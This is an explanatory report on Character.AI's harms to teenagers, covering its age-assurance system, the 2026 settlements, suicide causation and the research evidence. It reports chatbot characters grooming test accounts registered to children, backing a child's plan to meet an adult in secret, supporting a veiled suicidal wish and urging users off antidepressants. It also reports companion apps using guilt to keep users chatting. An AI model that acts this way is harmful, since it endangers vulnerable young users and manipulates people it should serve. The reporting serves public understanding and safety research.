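The filters stopped several characters from starting a sexual scene, but the conversation around it continued. After the filter blocked one 21-year-old character's message to Olivia, the character urged her to move to a "private chat", although the chat was already private. The researchers compared this to predators who move a child to a less supervised app, and they asked whether the training data included predatory conversations. It may have, but the model could also have learned the phrase from ordinary online role-play.

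In another chat, "Emma", aged 13, told an "Autism Therapist" character that a 19-year-old man she knew online had asked her on a date. The character asked her age, but the filter blocked her answer. Although she had already given her age earlier in the chat, the character then praised her plan to lie to her parents and visit an adult man's flat.

The test shows that, about eight months after its release, the teen model could produce this material on accounts that the company had every reason to treat as children's, but not how often real teenagers encountered it. ParentsTogether Action counted harmful replies but did not say what share of all replies they were. Its researchers sometimes raised sensitive topics to see how a character would respond. They also dropped dull characters, which skewed the longer conversations toward more engaging ones. Common Sense Media reached a similar conclusion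 in its own testing. It saw some positive behaviour but repeatedly obtained advice that could lead to serious harm if followed.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, published Character.AI's own figures for July to September 2025 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, which covers four companies. Character.AI had 37 people working on safety, including 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. eSafety considered this a limited number for a service of its size. Over those three months, the company confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm material and 3,164 about pornography. Those totals are small for a service with about 20 million monthly users, but they include only what users chose to report, and a teenager enjoying a forbidden role-play has little reason to report it.

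Character.AI did better than its smaller competitors in some respects. It was the only one of the four that directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages.

### The decision to end open-ended chat

By autumn 2025 Character.AI was under pressure from regulators as well as families. In September the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into how companion chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, affected children, according to Fortune (2025). The FTC can require companies to answer questions for a study without accusing them of breaking the law, so the inquiry was not a finding against Character.AI. The Colorado and New York families sued the same month, and states were beginning to pass laws on companion chatbots.

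On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day, then to less. MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025) summarised the company's post, which cited the "evolving landscape around AI and teens" and questions from regulators. The company also promised to fund an independent nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, to work on the safety of AI entertainment.

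Karandeep Anand, the chief executive, called the decision the right thing to do. He pointed to OpenAI's acknowledgement that long conversations with chatbots can become unpredictable. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella) reported that the company's post described the changes as "extraordinary steps" and more conservative than those of its peers. Fewer than 10% of the company's roughly 20 million monthly users said they were minors, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* (Edwards, 2025). The company could therefore probably bear the loss of business, though the true share of minors was presumably higher.

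Teenagers could still make videos with characters. On the day the ban took effect, the company launched "Stories", which it called a "guided way to create and explore fiction", according to *Character.AI will offer interactive 'Stories' to kids instead of open-ended chat*. Guided stories leave less room for the kind of continuing personal relationship at the centre of the lawsuits.

Meetali Jain, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Bloomberg Law that the company should have had age limits when it launched (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). She also said the ban did not change the incentives behind the product's design, which could manipulate adults too.

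Jain also objected that the company had not addressed how suddenly losing access might affect young people who had become emotionally dependent on a character. Jenny Radesky, a University of Michigan paediatrician who advised the ParentsTogether Action researchers, had warned that lonely teenagers were among the most likely to develop that dependence, so a ban would be hardest on users who were already vulnerable. Two of the families' cases give some reason for concern. Sewell died five days after his parents confiscated his phone, and Nina, the girl in the New York case, attempted suicide after her mother blocked the app. Both children lost access abruptly, but neither case proves that losing it was the cause.

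The company's four-week reduction was gentler than that. Teenagers could still read their old chats, according to Edwards. But the average user spent a little over an hour a day on the platform, so the initial two-hour limit would have affected mainly the heaviest users. Anand said user complaints would not change the decision and that he accepted losing some users.

### How the age checks work

A ban on under-18s is only as good as the company's ability to identify them. KGI, a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, describes age assurance in KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) as a set of complex systems that companies are deploying on a large scale for the first time. Character.AI's version has up to four steps:

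1. **Declared age.** The user enters a date of birth. Anyone who admits to being under 18 goes to the restricted service.
2. **Estimation from behaviour.** A model developed by the company estimates the age of new and existing users. It considers the types of characters they choose, along with other data from the site and from outside firms, according to a copy of The Verge's report, *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. PiunikaWeb (2025) adds that it uses login information. Most users do not have to do anything at this stage.
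3. **Selfie.** If the model predicts that a user is under 18, the company restricts the account immediately. An adult who wants to return to the full service can submit a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company, which estimates age from the face.
4. **Identity document.** If the selfie does not give a clear answer, the user can show government identification, PiunikaWeb reported.

Each step can mistake a minor for an adult or an adult for a minor. A 16-year-old who picks the same characters as adults may never trigger a check, and an adult who likes school stories may have to prove their age. Selfie checks can also fail for people who look younger or older than they are. RoboRhythms' blog post *Character AI Age Verification When the Selfie Locks You Out* describes recurring complaints on Reddit from young-looking adults who could read their chats but not reply. These complaints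 show that the errors happen, but not how often.

Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes on a service this large. To illustrate with invented error rates, suppose that a tenth of 20 million users are minors and that the behavioural model is wrong about 5% of people in each group. It would miss 100,000 minors and restrict 900,000 adults, who would hold nearly a third of the restricted accounts. A more cautious model would catch more minors but also restrict more adults.

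Adults whom the model wrongly restricts can appeal with a selfie, but minors whom it mistakes for adults never have to submit one, so the later steps don't catch them. A teenager who is flagged might also use an older sibling's face or document. Anand acknowledged that people can always get around age checks.

The system also reduces users' privacy. Some adults must send a photograph of their face or identity document to an outside company to continue conversations they may consider intimate. The behavioural model infers information about all users from the characters they choose. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, it said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that its privacy practices were unchanged. However, according to Giella, the assets for sale included the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

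### Further changes and tests in 2026

The ban took effect at different times in different countries. At first only users in the United States saw the age checks, according to PiunikaWeb. Character.AI told eSafety that it introduced the checks in Australia in early 2026, and it ended under-18 chat there at about the same time.

During 2026 the company also announced better ways to direct users to mental health support, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users, according to Giella. The company told eSafety it was adding sentiment analysis, which judges whether text is positive, negative or neutral. This could detect despair in a message without the usual keywords, but it could also mistake a sad story for a real crisis, and it might have scored Sewell's affectionate last exchange as positive.

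The outside tests published after the ban were less informative about teenagers. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, a reporter tried in October 2026 to reproduce the behaviour alleged in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company but could not. The lawsuit quoted conversations from 2025. The result is mildly encouraging, but an informal test by one person can easily miss a failure that appears only with certain characters or after many messages.

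Consumer Federation of America (2026) tested chatbot characters that users consulted about their mental health and found that the safeguards weakened as the chats went on. Two characters eventually supported a user's wish to come off antidepressants and offered a personalised plan for doing so. One encouraged the user to follow its advice over a doctor's.

A test of the ban would need to measure how many teenagers the age checks miss. Researchers would need to give teenagers' accounts false adult birth dates and see how long the system took to detect them. Repeating the ParentsTogether Action study with accounts registered to children would not measure this, because those accounts can no longer open a chat.

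## The settlement of January 2026

Six weeks after Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for teenagers took effect, the families and the companies began telling federal courts in four states that they had agreed to settle. In the first filing, on 6 January 2026, the two sides asked a federal judge in Texas to pause the case and announced a settlement that they expected to resolve similar cases too, according to *Parties Seek Stay After Possible Settlement Of AI Chatbot Suit* (Mealey's, 2026).

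The next day, the parties in Garcia's case told the Florida court they had reached a "mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims between them", according to AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026). A mediator is a neutral person who helps the two sides negotiate but, unlike the arbitrator in the Texas case, cannot impose a result. The parties also asked to pause the cases in Colorado and New York, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026).

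Character Technologies, its two founders and Google joined the Florida agreement, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) also lists Alphabet among the companies likely to settle. Garcia had dropped Alphabet from her case, but the other families had sued it.

### A closed case and an unfinished agreement

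Judge Conway learned of the settlement on 7 January and dismissed and closed Garcia's case that day. The parties then had 90 days to complete their agreement or to reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. But AP's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that judges still had to approve the agreements.

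Both reports can be right, because closing a case and approving a settlement are separate steps. Conway's order closed the lawsuit while the parties still had only an agreement in principle, not a signed contract. If negotiations had failed within the 90 days, Garcia could have asked to reopen the case. To approve a settlement, a judge examines its terms, usually because one of the people giving up a claim is a child.

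The rule that let Garcia and the Texas mothers cancel their children's contracts with Character.AI also makes settling with a child risky for a defendant, because the child might take the money and still sue later. A parent can negotiate for the child, but their interests may conflict. The parents in these cases had claims of their own, and money that goes to a parent or lawyer does not go to the child. A judge's approval protects the child from a poor bargain and gives the defendant more confidence that the case is over. The *Order Granting Petition to Approve Settlement and Compromise of Minor's Claim* (2026), issued by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in an unrelated lawsuit, refers to federal judges' "special duty" to safeguard the interests of minors.

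This reasoning applies most clearly to B.R. in Texas, T.S. in Colorado and Nina in New York, who were still children. J.F. was 17 when his mother sued in December 2024, so he had turned 18 by the settlement and could in principle agree to it himself. Sewell and Juliana had died, and their parents were settling claims for themselves and their children's estates. State law can still require approval then, for example if a young brother or sister is due part of the money.

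A judge can approve a settlement without its terms becoming public. In the California case, the child's side asked the court to seal both the agreement and the request for approval (docket entry for *Administrative Motion to File Under Seal*, 2026).

### What followed in each court

On 10 April 2026, three days after the original 90-day period ended, the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida extended the Florida parties' deadline to request a final order or reopen the case. An order the court issued on 11 June mentions the extension but no final judgment.

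By 31 July, the parties in the Colorado suits had told the judges that they had signed settlement agreements and were waiting for "necessary judicial approvals of a minor settlement", according to MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026). A "minor settlement" is one involving a child, in this case probably T.S.

| Case | First step in January 2026 | Latest reported step |
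|---|---|---|
| *Garcia*, Florida | Court dismissed and closed the case | Court extended the deadline for a final order in April and settled a dispute over legal fees in June |
| *A.F. and A.R.*, Texas | Joint request to pause the case | No later step reported |
| *Montoya*, Colorado | Request to pause the case | Parties had signed agreements by 31 July |
| *E.S.*, Colorado | Request to pause the case | Parties had signed agreements by 31 July; approval of a child's settlement apparently still pending |
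| *P.J.*, New York | Request to pause the case | No later step reported |

A judge had still not approved at least one settlement almost seven months after the announcement, so it is not clear that all five cases ended in a final dismissal. Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Any family still waiting for approval or payment was then dealing with a bankrupt company, though Google had also signed the Colorado agreements.

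The dispute over legal fees began on 12 February, when an Orlando firm, Newsome Law, filed a charging lien, a lawyer's claim to part of the money a client wins. Law360 reported that the firm said it had not been told about the deal. Newsome Law told the court that one of its salaried employees had started work on the case in January 2025 and signed an agreement with the family the next month. The agreement supposedly gave the lawyers a percentage of any verdict or settlement.

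The court ordered the firm to prove this with documents. The firm's records showed that the lawyer had worked for a related firm and joined Newsome Law only in April 2025. The firm produced no signed agreement. The court called the firm's statement "demonstrably untrue" and struck the lien. The ruling did not include the size of the settlement or the share that Garcia's lawyers would receive.

### What the parties disclosed

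The public record contains little about the terms:

- The parties did not disclose any amounts. The fee dispute is good evidence that Garcia's settlement involved money. Ferraro Law, which represented her lawyers in that dispute, wrote that Newsome Law wanted part of the "expected financial recovery".
- Nobody has said who would pay. Google signed the Colorado agreements, but a defendant can sign a settlement and leave the payment to another defendant or an insurer.
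- The court filings contain no admission of liability, as Nolan reported. The signed agreements may include an explicit denial, which is common, but they are not public.
- The parties did not announce any new change to the product. Character.AI had barred minors from open-ended chat before the settlement, and the families' lawyers never said that the agreements required the company to keep that ban.
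- The parties have not said whether the agreements contain a confidentiality clause. Such a clause can cover only the amount, or also the evidence and what the families may say about the company.

Character.AI declined to comment on 7 January, and Google did not respond to reporters. About a week later, Character.AI and the Social Media Victims Law Center, one of the firms representing the families, issued a joint statement describing a "comprehensive settlement in principle" of the lawsuits over alleged injuries to minors, according to Legal Newsline, which published the fullest account of it.

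In the statement, the law firm joined Character.AI in praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety. Garcia's lawyers had accused the company of deliberately marketing a dangerous product to children, so the praise was probably negotiated and is weak evidence of what the lawyers thought of the new safeguards. The two sides also said that the families would continue their "education and advocacy efforts", so the agreements evidently did not stop the families from campaigning about chatbots, though they may restrict what the families can say about their own cases.

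Google did not join the statement. A settlement without an admission allowed it to go on denying any part in designing the chatbot.

### What a settlement does in law

A settlement binds only the people and companies that agree to it. These families gave up their claims, but other users and governments could still sue. The Kentucky Attorney General sued Character Technologies and its founders on 8 January 2026, the day after the Florida filing. Federal evidence rules generally bar other families from using the settlement as proof of fault. This encourages companies to settle, which they sometimes do even when they think they would win.

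If a defendant does not pay, the family can sue for breach of contract. They may also be able to return to the original judge, but the Supreme Court held in *Kokkonen v. Guardian Life* (1994) that a federal court does not automatically keep the power to enforce a settlement after dismissing a case. The judge has to include the terms in the dismissal order or expressly keep that power, so the wording of the final order in Florida could matter.

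The settlement also creates no precedent, since no court decided whether Character.AI was defective or caused anyone's death. Conway's May 2025 order on free speech and product liability still stands, but it decided only whether the case could continue. Other judges can follow it if they find it persuasive, but they do not have to. Calvert lists three questions that settlements will not resolve: whether a chatbot is a product or a service, what causes a particular suicide, and whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes.

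By settling, the defendants lost the chance to have an appeals court overturn Conway's order. They also avoided the risk that the court would agree with her in a ruling that would bind federal trial judges in Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

The settlement also makes the evidence less likely to become public. Lawyers exchange most evidence privately before trial, and outsiders usually see only what the lawyers file openly or present in court. A trial would have made public much of what Garcia's lawyers had gathered, including the founders' sworn testimony. Outsiders can still ask the judge to unseal documents already in the court file, and people suing in other cases can demand the same records from the companies.

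### Why the two sides may have settled

None of the parties publicly explained why they settled, so their reasons can only be inferred. A trial was some way off because both sides in Garcia's case were still gathering evidence.

Delay was probably a major consideration for the families. If they had won at trial, the defendants would almost certainly have appealed on the free-speech question, and the verdict could have been overturned. The Texas families had already spent much of 2025 in the arbitration dispute. The Colorado and New York families had sued only in September 2025, so they could avoid years of litigation by joining a settlement that the Florida and Texas cases had helped bring about.

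The families also risked losing in front of a jury. They would have had to show that the chatbots caused the harm, and some of the children had other difficulties. In Garcia's case, Character.AI could have repeated its claim that Sewell rewrote some of the most explicit messages himself. A trial would have exposed the children's sexual conversations and medical histories to strangers, and the surviving children might have had to testify, as J.F. already had in the arbitration dispute.

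Lawyers in injury cases usually work for a share of the money recovered and are paid nothing if they lose, so a guaranteed payment would have appealed to the families' lawyers as well. Lawyers' own interest in settling is one reason judges review settlements made for children.

The companies probably worried about how the evidence would affect a jury. Sewell's last exchange with the Daenerys character is easy to understand and distressing to read, whatever its legal significance. Wilkins, a journalist at Futurism, thought the companies likely feared that a trial would expose their internal communications. This is plausible, particularly for Google, given its internal warnings about LaMDA, but Wilkins did not cite anyone involved in the decision to settle.

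Settling all the cases together also benefited the companies more than settling one would have. If they had paid Garcia and kept fighting the others, the remaining families could have used what her lawyers had learned. Character.AI had also just barred minors from open-ended chat, which probably made it easier to estimate how many future claims to expect, and a company is more willing to pay for past injuries if it does not expect many new ones.

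The cost of the lawsuits also mattered. Law360 lists ten law firms in the Texas case alone, counting both sides. Google could afford the legal costs more easily than Character.AI could. Character.AI later told the bankruptcy court that "potential litigation related liabilities" had contributed to its financial problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

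The founders had a further reason to settle, since the court had not yet ruled on their attempt to be dismissed from the Florida case. If it had ruled against them, a jury could have ordered them to pay damages personally.

### The argument over secrecy

The best reason for a confidential settlement in these cases is the children's privacy. Several of the families used initials or a false name to protect a living child. Publishing the terms could reveal how lawyers had valued that child's injuries and how much money the child was about to receive. Confidentiality may also bring families more money, since a defendant that wants to discourage other lawsuits will pay extra to keep the amount secret. A family that needs to pay for a child's psychiatric treatment has no duty to refuse that money for the sake of a public trial.

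Secrecy harms people outside the agreement. Parents and regulators lose evidence about how a company designed its product and what it knew about the dangers. Other families have to gather that evidence again, at their own expense, and cannot tell whether a settlement offer is reasonable. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because other chatbot companies cannot see how much it cost Character.AI and Google to end these cases.

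Most of the arguments for privacy concern the children and the payments, while the public has more to gain from seeing the companies' safety records. The parties could keep the amounts and the children's conversations secret and still release internal test results or warnings from employees. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act makes a similar distinction by voiding any part of an agreement that conceals a "public hazard", which can include a product that has caused injury and is likely to do so again. Whether a chatbot qualifies is debatable, and someone would first have to challenge the agreement in court.

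## Whether the chatbots caused the harm: the question no jury decided

The January 2026 settlement came before any jury decided whether Character.AI's chatbots had caused the children's injuries and deaths. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicted that negligence and wrongful death claims of this kind would probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

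### What the families had to prove

To prove causation, a family has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct or defective product, which lawyers call "but-for" causation. It also has to show that the harm was a foreseeable result. In a civil trial, the jury decides whether each is more likely than not true. The chatbot does not have to be the only cause.

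The answer to the but-for question depends on which alternative the jury considers. Garcia said a proper warning would have led her to keep Sewell off the app, so on that claim the jury would have compared what happened with how his life would have gone without Character.AI. On the missing age checks, the jury would have asked whether a check would have stopped a boy who had already opened a second account from his mother's computer.

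Judge Conway's finding that the app created a foreseeable risk concerned only the duty of care. Causation, usually a matter for the jury, requires the particular injury to be a foreseeable and substantial result, as the law firm Searcy Denney explains using a Florida Supreme Court case, *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.*

### The rule on suicide and its exceptions

Courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent intervening cause, a separate act that prevents a defendant's carelessness from being the legal cause of the death. In *Guice v. Enfinger*, a 1980 Florida case, a prisoner died by suicide in a jail's sick bay the night before his expected release. The court ruled for the sheriff's office because the prisoner had never threatened or attempted suicide, so the officers had no particular reason to expect it.

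The rule has never been absolute. The Florida District Court of Appeal (1973) accepted that an injured person could recover damages for a suicide attempt if there was an adequate causal link to the defendant's wrongdoing, though it noted that courts used several tests for what was adequate. In *Schmelz v. Sheriff of Monroe County*, another Florida court explained that an intervening act does not break the chain of causation if it was foreseeable.

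The case of Shawn Wyke, a 13-year-old, shows how a family can meet this test. Shawn attempted suicide twice at his Florida school in the days before he died at home in October 1989. School officials knew something of both attempts but did not arrange counselling or tell his mother. The trial judge let a jury decide the negligence claim, according to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. According to Judge Fay's summary, experts who testified on the but-for question concluded that Shawn would not have died that day if school staff had been properly trained in suicide prevention.

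Doctors are another exception. In *Chirillo v. Granicz* (2016), as summarised by Justia, a patient with a history of depression had died by suicide. The Florida Supreme Court held that her doctor had no duty to prevent the suicide but did have a duty to treat her with proper care, and it left causation to a jury.

### How each side would have argued

Garcia's lawyers argued that Sewell's death was the "predictable result" of months of manipulation by the app's characters, according to the Tech Justice Law Project. They could have compared him to Shawn Wyke, because Sewell had told the Daenerys character about his suicidal thoughts. The defendants could have replied that the school's staff knew about a particular child, whereas probably nobody at Character.AI had read Sewell's messages. That reply would have been strong on actual knowledge, but weaker against the claim that a company inviting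 children to confide in its product should have had some way to notice.

The defendants could also have cited an Eleventh Circuit ruling (2024) that two people's overdose deaths were not a foreseeable result of alleged negligence over a van accident. The court said the most similar cases were ones where someone injured by a defendant's carelessness later died by suicide. But the court applied Georgia law, and the van accident had nothing to do with suicide, which the Daenerys character had discussed with Sewell.

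Garcia's evidence on the but-for question included the timing of her son's decline, his journal and his last exchange with the chatbot. The defendants could have pointed to his anxiety and mood disorder, his trouble at school and the loss of his phone five days before he died. Most of the difficulties described in the complaint began after he started using the app, but the dates alone cannot show whether the app caused them or they were the start of a mental illness that would have appeared anyway.

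Juliana Peralta's parents would have found foreseeability easier to prove, because their lawyers alleged that she told characters several times that she planned to end her life. But-for causation would have been harder to prove if the only failure was not referring her to a crisis line. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. Juliana's parents could have argued that the chatbot should have done more, such as ending the role-play or alerting an adult.

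Techdirt's *Human Problems* called claims like these "a stretch" under traditional legal principles because so many overlapping factors contribute to a suicide. *Differences in Suicide Rates, by Race and Ethnicity and Age Group*, from the CDC, the US public health agency, also states that suicide has no single cause. Multiple causes make causation harder to prove, but they do not defeat the claim, because the legal test is only whether the death would have happened without this particular factor, and several factors can each have been necessary.

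The suicide rule mattered only in cases where a child had died or attempted suicide. Other families still had to prove that the chatbots, rather than something else in the child's life, had caused the isolation, self-harm or other injuries.

### What teenagers report

Most American teenagers use chatbots, but far fewer use them for emotional support. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and found that 64% used chatbots and about three in ten of all those surveyed used them daily. Nine per cent had used Character.AI and 59% had used ChatGPT, according to Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily*. In Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 12% said they had received emotional support from a chatbot.

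*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. About 19% said they had sought a chatbot's advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13% in a similar survey a year earlier. Of those who had, 92% found the advice at least somewhat helpful and 63% had told nobody about it. The researchers did not ask which chatbots people used, and they warned that the chatbots' flattery might explain some of the high ratings. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of safety, since Sewell too was grateful for his chats.

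A larger survey links emotional use of AI to poor mental health. The Jed Foundation (2026), a suicide-prevention nonprofit, surveyed more than 5,500 students in 21 US schools and districts. Nearly three in five had used AI when sad, stressed or lonely, and more than one in ten talked to it for companionship. Students who used AI in these ways were lonelier and more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The schools were already enrolled in the foundation's programmes, so they may not be typical.

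The larger difficulty is that distress could lead young people to use chatbots as easily as chatbots could cause distress. Kayla Anderson, who led the research, told NPR that the data could not show which came first (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). The Jed Foundation and Surgo Health separately surveyed more than 1,300 people aged 13 to 24, and 65% of those who used AI for their mental health said they had nobody they trusted to confide in. Those people would probably have had worse mental health than their peers even without chatbots.

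*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* provides the most direct evidence of harmful messages, from a survey of 3,466 US adolescents. Almost 15% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These figures are high, but they depend on how the teenagers interpreted the messages and do not show how many acted on them.

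### How chatbots answer suicidal statements

Researchers usually test this by sending a chatbot a message from an imaginary user and having people rate the reply. Zuromski and colleagues reviewed these studies in August 2026. They have a stake in the subject because they work for Crisis Text Line, which offers human counselling by text message, but they report successes as well as failures.

Chatbots generally do well when a user states an intention plainly or asks for dangerous information, and newer models do better than older ones. They do worse when the risk is ambiguous or the warning signs are spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often talk. In one study of indirect statements, chatbots replied inappropriately at least 20% of the time. In another, unsafe content increased as conversations went on. Companion chatbots tend to do worse than general assistants and rarely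 suggest crisis services unless the user asks.

One test resembles Sewell's last exchange. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten therapy and companion chatbots with three fictional teenagers who proposed harmful ideas. One was a girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity". Zuromski and colleagues report that 30% of the chatbots, or three of the ten, supported her, apparently without detecting that she meant suicide. The sample was small, and Clark did not choose the chatbots at random.

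*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported newer research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. Detecting distress and responding to it are therefore separate problems.

These tests would have helped the families show that the danger was real and that the companies could have found it. They provide little evidence of but-for causation because the user is imaginary. Most also consist of a single message and reply, while Sewell used Character.AI for ten months.

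### Studies of loneliness, dependence and mood

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) measured users' well-being with questions about life satisfaction, loneliness, social support and the like. People who used chatbots more in general reported higher well-being, but those who used them for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a lot about themselves. This suggests that the type of use matters more than the amount, but the study cannot rule out that unhappy people are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots.

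Studies that follow people over time can show what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being and that less human contact accounted for the link. But a large study described in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* found that depression and anxiety predicted later dependence on AI. The psychologist Anne Maheux suggested to NPR that both could be true. A lonely teenager may turn to a chatbot, see friends less and become lonelier.

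A randomised trial assigns people to groups by chance, so its results don't depend on who chooses to use a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Guingrich and Graziano had some participants chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, and others play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot in a follow-up four weeks later. This is good evidence against the idea that companion chatbots are addictive for everyone, but much weaker evidence about a lonely 14-year-old who sought one out and used it for most of a year.

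The design of companion apps may matter too. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six such apps. When users said goodbye, five of the apps responded with tactics, such as making users feel guilty, that kept them talking longer.

There is also evidence of benefit. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) cites research in which companion chatbots reduced loneliness and eased distress. In a study of adult students cited by Zuromski and colleagues, 3% of users said an AI companion had prevented them from attempting suicide. Nobody can check what those users would have done without the companion, and the families faced the same difficulty in showing that the chatbots caused harm.

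Zuromski and colleagues found no study that had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their risk of suicide. The research makes the families' account plausible but does not establish how often, if ever, a chatbot causes a suicide.

### How many deaths to expect by chance

Some teenagers who use any popular app will die by suicide even if the app has no effect on them. Character.AI's records showed more than 2.1 million US accounts with a declared age under 18 by March 2025, according to a notice from state attorneys general summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Suppose each account belonged to a different teenager. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026), an analysis of CDC data, gives an adolescent suicide rate of 5.7 per 100,000 for 2024. The expected number of deaths in a year is then:

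2,100,000 × 5.7 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 120

The answer depends heavily on age. In the table, the first and last rows use 2024 rates from the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), and the middle row uses KFF's rate.

| Assumed ages of the 2.1 million users | Deaths per 100,000 a year | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 to 14 | 2.3 | 48 |
| Average for adolescents | 5.7 | 120 |
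| All 15 to 19 | 9.4 | 197 |

The number of users is also uncertain. Some people had several accounts or soon stopped using the app, while some minors claimed to be adults. The middle estimate would rise to about 240 if users were already at twice the average risk when they signed up, which is possible because many lonely teenagers turn to chatbots.

The settled cases included two deaths, in November 2023 and February 2024. By the end of 2025, the known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies involved seven suicides, some by adults, according to Psychiatric Times (2026). These counts cannot show that chatbots raise the suicide rate, because far more than seven suicides would be expected among users even if chatbots had no effect. They also do not measure the harm, because most bereaved families never sue and some may not know that their child used a chatbot.

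Even a complete count of deaths might not reveal a real effect. If Character.AI raised its users' risk by 10%, there would be about 12 extra deaths a year on top of 120, but chance alone would typically move the total by about 11 from one year to the next (the square root of 120). National figures are even less informative. Suicide rates among Americans aged 10 to 24 were lower in 2024 than in 2021, according to The Jed Foundation's *New CDC Data Show Youth Suicide Rates Are Declining*. That decline is evidence against a very large effect from chatbots, but a small one could easily go undetected.

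None of this rules out causation in a particular case. A chatbot could prevent some suicides and cause others, leaving the total unchanged. A court can also examine evidence that national statistics don't include. Patients die in hospital every day, but a jury can use one patient's chart, which records the dose and what followed, to find that the wrong drug caused that death.

Sewell's chats are somewhat like that chart, because they record what the character told him, how he answered and how soon afterwards he died. But a chart is more useful, because doctors know what an overdose does to the body, and nobody knows as much about what a chatbot's message does to a distressed teenager. The chats also leave out much of his life. To judge what would have happened without the app, a jury would have needed his journal, his medical and school records, and testimony from people who knew him.

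### What data could answer the question

Zuromski and colleagues propose following teenagers at high risk, for example after a stay in a psychiatric hospital, and asking them several times a day about their mood, suicidal thoughts and sources of support. Participants could share their chat transcripts so that researchers could see whether distress rose before or after particular conversations. Because suicide deaths are rare, such a study could show how chatbots affect suicidal thoughts much sooner than it could show an effect on deaths.

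Character Technologies holds the best existing data. The state attorneys general list the text of conversations, audio calls and behavioural data among its records, and *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) describes the data the company collected through chats as sensitive. The company used information about current experiments when it built prompts, so it probably knows which users received which version of its service. If it assigned those versions at random, researchers could compare how often users of each version later expressed suicidal thoughts. Studying deaths would require matching accounts with government death records, strict privacy protections and many more users than any one lawsuit involves.

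Other companies hold similar information. *Inside Character.AI and OpenAI's Policy Changes* reports OpenAI's disclosure that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 1.2 million people, show signs of suicidal intent or excessive emotional attachment. OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use in autumn 2026, according to Chakarian (2026) in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*. Researchers cannot tell from a count of distressed users whether the chatbot made them better or worse. They would also need to know how the same people were doing before they started using it and what happened to them afterwards.

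## The states' lawsuits and Kentucky's unredacted complaint

Some of Character.AI's internal records became public in October 2026 through a Kentucky lawsuit that the families' settlement could not end. The state's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character Technologies, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas on 8 January 2026, the day after the settlement filing in Florida. It was the first state lawsuit over harm from a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026).

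### Why the settlement did not bind Kentucky

The families could give up their own rights to sue, but not Kentucky's. According to the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), Coleman sued in the state's "sovereign and parens patriae capacity". A state acts as sovereign when it enforces its own laws, and the doctrine of *parens patriae* (Latin for "parent of the country") lets it sue to protect its residents.

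The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002). A worker had agreed to arbitrate any dispute with his employer, but the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination had not, so the Court let the agency sue over his dismissal. By the same logic, the terms of service that sent the Texas families to arbitration would not bind Kentucky.

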